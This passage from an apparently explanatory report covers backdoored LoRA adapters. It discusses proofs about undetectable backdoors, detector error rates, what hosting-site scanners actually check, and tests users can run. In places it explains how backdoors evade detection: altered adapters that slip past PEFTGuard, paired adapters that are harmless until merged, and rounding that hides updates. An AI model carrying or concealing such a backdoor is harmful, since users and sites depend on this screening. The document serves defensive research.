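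The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class, but that none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two identically behaving programs a scrambled version came from. Neural networks in general can simulate such circuits, but it isn't known whether low-rank changes to one fixed base model can.

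Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a very fast defence when inputs are uniformly random: the defender rejects any input that goes through unusually many questions. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs can only be reached after many questions, and random inputs rarely get that far. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches 30 questions less than once in a million times. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it depends on how the model reached its answer.

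*LoRAScan* (2026) applies a similar idea to LoRA adapters, without a proof. At about 5% of the places where an adapter attaches to the base model, activity is stable on clean inputs but spikes when a trigger is present. The method finds these places before deployment and rejects inputs that cause a spike. It stopped 98.49% of triggered prompts, and the paper describes its error rate on clean ones as small.

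Christiano and colleagues' guarantees don't extend to uploaded adapters, even when the method works. The guarantees assume the trigger is drawn at random, which prevents an attacker from fitting the trigger and the advertised behaviour to each other. Someone who uploads an adapter can do this because they choose the trigger and also train the behaviour.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

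Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, and an untrusted model is accurate on nearly all random inputs. The attacker submits an input x* on which the model is wrong. The defender runs the model on two random points on a line through x* instead of on x* itself. If the model outputs 5 and 7 at distances 1 and 2 from x*, extending the line gives 3 at x*. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median, so a few wrong outputs don't affect the result.

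This takes no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions n. But it amplifies the model's small errors, because the random points tend to be far from x*. To guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs.

Here the defender wants an answer that would be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The answer may still be wrong, but the attacker can influence it only within the allowed error. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also describe a method that rebuilds an entire clean model for another family of functions, which includes shallow decision trees.

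| | Screening a file | Judging an input | Correcting an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender gets | Adapter and base model | Full model and one input | Queries to the model and one input |
| Who picks the input | There is none | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender decides | Whether a backdoor exists | Whether this input triggers it | What a clean model would answer |
| What makes a guarantee possible | No known condition for LoRA | A random trigger and a simple enough class | Correct answers with a known simple form |

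The condition in the last column concerns the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control. This condition also prevents the method from being used on language models, because no known rule combines the verdicts on two random prompts into the verdict on a third, and a chat model's answers have no simple form. Fine-mixing, which weakened a backdoor in Sun and colleagues' test, has a similar aim but no such guarantee.

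Smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and averages the answers, requires less knowledge of the task. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that it can neutralise small triggers if the true answers vary smoothly. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues are more pessimistic about smoothing because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input.

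### How a perfect score fits with an impossibility theorem

PEFTGuard, WSD and Lelle's norm statistic all had perfect scores in some tests. These scores don't contradict an undetectability theorem, which establishes that some attack defeats every efficient detector. Each score covers only the attacks in one collection, and the attack in the theorem isn't among them.

Nearly all the language-model adapters in those collections got their backdoors from poisoned training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues remark that such backdoors are probably detectable, citing Tran and colleagues' spectral method. They don't prove this, and someone screening an adapter can't run that method without the training data. Still, high scores on poisoned adapters are about what one would expect from the theory.

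Suppose a detector catches every adapter backdoored by poisoning and flags 1% of clean ones. If somebody found an undetectable attack on adapters, the detector would flag about 1% of the adapters backdoored with that attack.

| Backdoored adapters made by poisoning | Made by the undetectable attack | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 1% |

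Every row uses the same detector, and only the attackers' habits change. Recall therefore depends on the population of attackers as well as the detector. The altered adapters that got past PEFTGuard fall between the two extremes, because they evaded one known detector but nobody has proved that they would evade another.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that detection is fundamentally limited and that researchers should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without finding them. For adapters, that conclusion is stronger than the proofs support. Poisoning a few dozen examples is far easier than building a cryptographic backdoor, so a detector that catches only poisoned adapters could still stop many real attacks. But even if it scores well, it can't certify that an adapter is clean unless someone can justify a limit on what the attacker was able to do.

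## What hosting sites and individual users can check

A detector could stop many poisoned adapters before anyone downloads them, even if it can't certify an adapter as clean. Hosting sites are the natural place to run it because they receive every upload. Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, already scan uploads. But their documented scans check for malicious code, leaked passwords and similar problems, and none tests what an adapter has learned to do.

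### What the sites scan for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the site runs a malware scanner on every file each time someone changes a repository. Hugging Face also checks for dangerous code in pickle files (a format explained below) and for secrets that people upload by accident. Several outside companies add their own scans.

| Scan on Hugging Face | What it looks for |
|---|---|
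| ClamAV | Signatures of known malware |
| picklescan | Dangerous code in pickle files |
| TruffleHog | Passwords, access tokens and API keys |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Exploits in pickle, Keras and other model formats |
| JFrog | Code inside model files, and whether it is malicious |
| VirusTotal | Files that security companies already consider harmful |

Some of these descriptions make the scanners sound broader than they are. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, the scanner detects "malicious behavior" in models, but the page then describes a tool that finds code in a file and analyses what the code would do. VirusTotal (2025) names hidden backdoors among the risks of shared models, but the specialised tools it lists, such as picklescan and ModelScan, look for unsafe code.

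On Hugging Face, VirusTotal's check compares a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the hashes of known files. A newly trained adapter's hash matches none of them, so the check can't recognise a new backdoor. It could find exact copies of an adapter already known to be backdoored, but changing a single number in the file would change the hash and prevent a match.

Civitai's scans are similar. The sample file record in its *Model versions* documentation has fields for a pickle scan, a virus scan and several hashes, but none for a backdoor test. Civitai also restricts what models are for. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site banned models designed to generate the likeness of real people. Moderators can enforce such a rule only against behaviour that somebody has noticed, and an adapter's description and sample pictures won't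 reveal what it does when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that, by the company's own count, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025, so scanning for code at this scale is feasible. Detecting learned backdoors would need a different kind of test, because the harmful part of a backdoored adapter isn't code.

### Why a safe file format doesn't make an adapter safe

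Pickle is Python's standard way of saving data, and for years it was the usual format for model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data. One kind of instruction imports a function and another calls it, so opening the file can run any program the uploader chose. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page demonstrates this by adding a few instructions to a file that holds a short message. Opening the altered file runs an extra line of code and then returns the message as usual.

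Hugging Face's scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions they import. Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) says people who download models have little or no protection against malicious files.

Safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions to execute. A safetensors file has a header, which gives the name, shape and position of each matrix, followed by the numbers, which the software that opens the file copies into memory. *How to scan ML models* lists safetensors among the formats that store only data. Scanners can still check these files for other problems. The tool described in Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, for example, checks that the header is valid, that each matrix lies within the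 file, and that the metadata contains no suspicious content.

None of this affects a learned backdoor, because it consists of ordinary numbers in B and A and takes effect only when the model multiplies its input by them. Lelle's clean and backdoored rank-16 RFC 8472 adapters modify the same projections, so their matrices have the same names and shapes. In safetensors format, the two files could have identical headers and sizes, and both would pass every structural check.

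A site can therefore have an excellent policy on file formats without protecting users against backdoors. Arc en Ciel, a smaller site for image models, reports that every weight file it delivers normally is in a format other than pickle and has passed a structural check. These measures protect the user's computer, but a backdoored injection filter would still let attacks through.

### A scanner that does claim to find backdoors

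Promptfoo, which makes AI security tools, offers an optional weight distribution scanner that checks the weights themselves for "potential backdoors or trojaned models". It supports several formats, including safetensors. The scanner flags output neurons with unusually large weights, neurons whose weights point in a different direction from others in the same layer, and neurons with extreme individual values. It concentrates on the last layer, where Promptfoo expects to find most backdoors.

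Promptfoo gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the check, so its effectiveness is only a vendor's claim. The check is off by default for language models, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work on LoRA adapters. Most adapters don't change the last layer, and in the RFC 8472 experiment the layers that mattered were in the middle and later part of the network. The scanner would also need to multiply B by A to see the change to each neuron, and Promptfoo doesn't mention this step.

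The default threshold for unusually large weights is three standard deviations. If the sizes of the neurons' weights followed a bell curve, about one neuron in 740 would exceed it by chance, so a layer with 4,096 outputs would have five or six outliers even in a clean model. Promptfoo recommends higher thresholds for language models, which would reduce false alarms but might miss a small change.

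PEFTGuard, WSD, Z-PEFT and Lelle's norm statistic, by contrast, have error rates measured on labelled adapters, though they also have all the limits described earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner for whole models has measured error rates too.

### Harmful models found in public

Public sites have hosted harmful models. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* documentation names one that its scanner found, MustEr/gpt2-elite. OPSWAT, another security company, cites a 2026 JFrog report that counted, in public registries, roughly 495 malicious models that could steal credentials or take over a computer.

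These counts come from vendors, and the harms they list come from code that runs on the user's machine, so the counts don't measure how many shared adapters have a learned backdoor. The detection studies can't measure that either, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that backdoored adapters are rare. The sites' documented scans wouldn't find one, and a user who never types the trigger won't see anything to report. Even someone who saw the hidden behaviour might take it for an ordinary mistake. A survey could provide better evidence by scoring several thousand public adapters for one base model, probing the most suspicious, and publishing the prompts that set off any backdoor. It would give only a lower limit on the number of backdoored adapters, since the probes would miss some triggers.

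### What a flag is worth

Suppose a site holds 10,000 adapters, 10 of them backdoored, and runs a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On average the detector flags 9.5 of the backdoored adapters and 99.9 of the 9,990 clean ones, so about 9% of the flagged adapters are backdoored.

The 9% figure depends heavily on the assumed number of backdoored adapters. If there were 100 instead of 10, about half of the flags would be correct, and if there were only one, fewer than 1% would be. The figure depends just as heavily on the false-positive rate, which existing tests barely constrain. The table still assumes 10 backdoored adapters and 95% recall.

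| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 5.8% | 579 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 1,998 | 0.5% |

A detector that raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, as WSD did, could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%. Lelle's norm threshold can be expected to flag 20% of new clean adapters trained in the same way. So two detectors with perfect published scores might produce mostly false alarms on a real site.

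At a 1% false-positive rate, a flag raises the chance that an adapter is backdoored from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. An adapter without a flag has a chance of only about 1 in 20,000. A 1 in 12 chance justifies a closer look at a flagged adapter, but it is far too low to justify an accusation. Both estimates assume that real attackers use the kinds of attack on which the 95% recall was measured.

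### What a site could do with a flag

The most useful response to a flag is to queue the adapter for probing. In the example, running Lelle's battery of 21 phrases on all 109 flagged adapters would mean generating about 137,000 short answers, which is a modest job. Writing suitable test prompts for each adapter's task is harder. A site that can probe only 50 adapters a week doesn't need a threshold, since it can take the 50 with the highest scores.

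Hugging Face already treats leaked secrets in a similar way. When its scanner finds what looks like an access key, the site emails the owner if the key is "verified", meaning confirmed to work. A scan of an adapter's weights shows only that the adapter is statistically unusual, so the equivalent confirmation for a backdoor would be a pair of prompts, one with the trigger and one without, that anyone can run to reproduce the hidden behaviour.

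A site could also label adapters based on their weight scores. Hugging Face warns visitors when a scan marks a file as unsafe and advises the owner to remove the file. In the example, using the same warning for a weight score would be wrong 91% of the time. The label "Unusual weights, not yet tested" would be accurate, but many visitors would probably read it as "dangerous".

The site could ask the uploader how they trained the adapter. Arc en Ciel already asks people who publish a model for the base model, what they trained, any trigger words and known failures. An unusually high learning rate or an odd dataset might explain a high score. The answers could also help the site make a reference adapter that matches the suspect, which is what a weight-only detector most needs. If the uploader shares the data and settings, the site can train several adapters with them and check whether the original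 still stands out. An attacker could leave the poisoned examples out of the shared data, but the original might still look unusual beside adapters trained without them. This comparison would reveal little on a model like Qwen 2.5 7B, where random variation between training runs obscured the signal in Lelle's norm statistic.

Hosting sites should wait for a reproducible trigger before removing an adapter. On Civitai, archiving a model removes its files and download link, and taking it down also removes its pictures. A site that did either to every model flagged by a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would penalize about 100 honest uploaders for every nine or ten attackers.

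An honest uploader would also find it very hard to show that a flagged adapter is safe. When a malware scanner flags a file, the site can point to the code and the uploader can explain it. A weight-only detector's score doesn't identify anything specific to explain, and nobody can prove that no trigger exists. Some uploaders can't share their training data because it is private or belongs to a client. False alarms would probably be more common for people whose adapters differ most from the reference set, for example because they trained on a language that the references don't cover.

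False alarms also teach users to ignore warnings. This may already be a problem for code scanning. JFrog claims its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce on Hugging Face. JFrog is advertising its own product, but the claim would make little sense if false positives were rare.

### What screening costs

Analyzing the weights takes little compute. Lelle's norm statistic runs in less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. Pitzalis and colleagues timed the three other weight-only detectors on the same AG News adapters, using machines with 56 logical processor cores.

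| Detector | Time to train, including preparation | Time to screen the test set |
|---|---|---|
| WSD | 1.45 minutes | 0.67 minutes |
| Z-PEFT | 30.7 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| PEFTGuard | Stopped after 24 hours | About 1.2 hours |

WSD is about 20 times as fast as Z-PEFT and 109 times as fast as PEFTGuard, but it ranked these adapters no better than random guessing.

Z-PEFT would probably suit a large site better than its screening time suggests. Nearly all of the 13.6 minutes went on calculating singular values and the measures based on them. Classifying the adapters took 1.1 seconds. A site could calculate the measures once, when someone uploads an adapter, and store them. Pitzalis and colleagues needed 164 MiB to store them for 850 adapters, so 100,000 adapters would take about 19 GiB, compared with roughly 390 TiB for PEFTGuard's inputs. After retraining the classifier, the site could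 rescore the whole collection within minutes.

Producing the reference adapters takes much more computing time. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated WSD on 500 adapters for each base model, and they list the need for a new labelled set for each model family as a limitation. If training one adapter takes ten minutes on one graphics card, which is optimistic for large models, training 500 takes about three and a half days. Showing that a detector's false-positive rate is at most 0.1% needs about 3,000 more clean adapters, which would take another three weeks. This work must be repeated for each new base model, and partly repeated for a new LoRA variant.

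A hosting site can avoid some of this work because it already has adapters that researchers would have to train. Thousands of its uploads may share a popular base model, and if most are clean, the site can use them to measure how much ordinary adapters vary. It would still need to train backdoored examples for a detector that learns from both clean and backdoored adapters, but training 100 would take less than a day under the same assumption. Coverage would be good for popular base models and minimal for obscure ones, so an attacker might prefer an obscure one, even though it would reach fewer victims.

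### What an individual user can check

An individual user has an advantage over a hosting site because they know what they need the adapter for. They can spend an hour on one file and test it on their own inputs. The checks below go from easiest to most demanding, except the last, which helps even if all the others fail.

**Format and publisher.** A user should choose safetensors over pickle and read the site's scan results before downloading. A forum thread, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, mentions a setting that fetches them automatically. The user should also check the rest of the repository, since a safe weight file can sit next to a harmful script. A signature shows that an upload came from the holder of a particular key, but Hugging Face stresses that it doesn't guarantee the file is safe. A hash that matches the published one shows only that the download is the file the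 uploader published. These checks can expose malicious code or an impostor, but a backdoored adapter uploaded by its real author passes all of them.

The user can check whether the rank and projections listed in the configuration file match the matrices in the weight file, where the shorter side of each A matrix is the rank. A mismatch may mean that someone edited the file or combined parts of several adapters, and is worth asking the uploader about. A safetensors header can also contain notes on training, which Civitai's *ModelParseMetadata* tool extracts, but the uploader controls these notes, so they don't prove how the adapter was trained. The configuration is mainly useful for finding other adapters that would make a fair comparison.

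**Norms and spectra.** The user can calculate the norm and singular values of each ΔW, including the scaling factor, and compare them with those of other adapters for the same base model, rank and projections. This comparison needs more references than most people have. A clean adapter trained like the references has a one in two chance of scoring higher than a single reference, and a one in 21 chance of scoring higher than all of 20 references. Checking more statistics makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 references and 20 statistics, a clean adapter would have about a 62% chance of scoring higher than every reference on at least one statistic if the statistics were independent. They aren't, so the true figure is lower, but it is still better to choose one or two statistics before looking at the results.

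For most people this is the least useful check on the list. A very large deviation might reveal that the uploader trained with unusual settings or that the adapter does much more than its description says. A small deviation could have many innocent causes, and for many base models nobody has shown that any simple statistic detects backdoors.

**Probing.** The user can then run the adapter on its intended task, away from any real system, and compare the results with those of the base model alone. Hugging Face also advises testing models outside production. For an injection filter, the user can try a set of opening phrases like Lelle's, including technical citations, ordinary sentences, rare words and anything in the adapter's description that sounds like a trigger. For an image adapter, the user can try the advertised activation words alone and with common additions such as "high-quality".

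Realistic inputs are useful because they resemble what the user will send. If 300 typical inputs produce no strange answer, the rate of strange answers on such inputs is probably below 1%. This rules out a backdoor that the user would often set off by accident. It does not protect against an attacker who can send text to the model, because the attacker will choose an unusual input.

**Limits on the model.** Finally, a user can check the system around the adapter by considering the worst the adapter could do, and then remove the permissions that would make it serious. For example, a chat adapter can be denied access to passwords so that it can't leak them, and code from a coding adapter can be reviewed and tested before it runs. An injection filter should be one of several defences, so that an attacker who gets past it still can't make the main model send money or delete files. If a second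 filter comes from a different publisher, the attacker needs a phrase that gets past both.

None of these limits depends on guessing the trigger, and they also help against ordinary mistakes. They work less well when the harm is in the answer itself, as with bad medical advice, because the answer is what the user wanted from the model.

### When the adapter arrives merged into a full model

Some uploaders add their adapter to the base model and share only the result. The user then downloads one large file, about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. The file has no configuration listing the rank or the modified projections, and its checksum differs from the base model's, so the user can't immediately tell which parts have changed.

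To recover the weight update from a merged model by subtraction, the user has to know exactly which base model the uploader started from. The result also contains rounding errors. Suppose the base weights are around 0.02, the adapter typically changes each one by 0.0001, and the uploader saves the merged model in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can shift each weight by up to 0.00006, more than half of a typical change.

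These errors distort the statistics that detectors use. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a rank-16 update whose directions are equally strong, each of the 16 singular values is about 0.10. Rounding adds thousands of smaller singular values of at most about 0.005. The Frobenius norm rises by about 6%, but Lelle's threshold for the norm statistic depends on a difference of 1%. The largest singular value's share of their sum falls from 0.06 to about 0.01, because the small values add up to much more than the 16 real ones.

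The user can repair the damage in this example. The drop from 0.10 to 0.005 separates the adapter's singular values from those caused by rounding, so they can keep the first 16 and discard the rest. This requires decomposing the full matrix instead of using the fast calculation on B and A. Merging the reference adapters in the same way before measuring them also makes the comparison fairer.

In other cases, subtracting the base model can't recover the original adapter. If the uploader compresses the merged model to 4 bits, the rounding errors can be dozens of times larger than the adapter's changes to the weights and hide them completely. If they merge several adapters, subtraction gives only the sum, and a user can't tell which adapter a suspicious direction came from. If they continue training all the weights after merging, the update no longer has low rank, and a detector calibrated on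 LoRA adapters doesn't apply.

Probing doesn't require a separate adapter file, since BAIT and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner both work on whole models. Merging helps with the paired adapters from *LoRango*, which look harmless until combined, because probing the merged model tests the combination. In Lelle's threat model, the user downloads the adapter and then merges it. Such a user should run the weight checks before merging and keep the original file, since another user may later find a trigger and want to know which adapter it came from.
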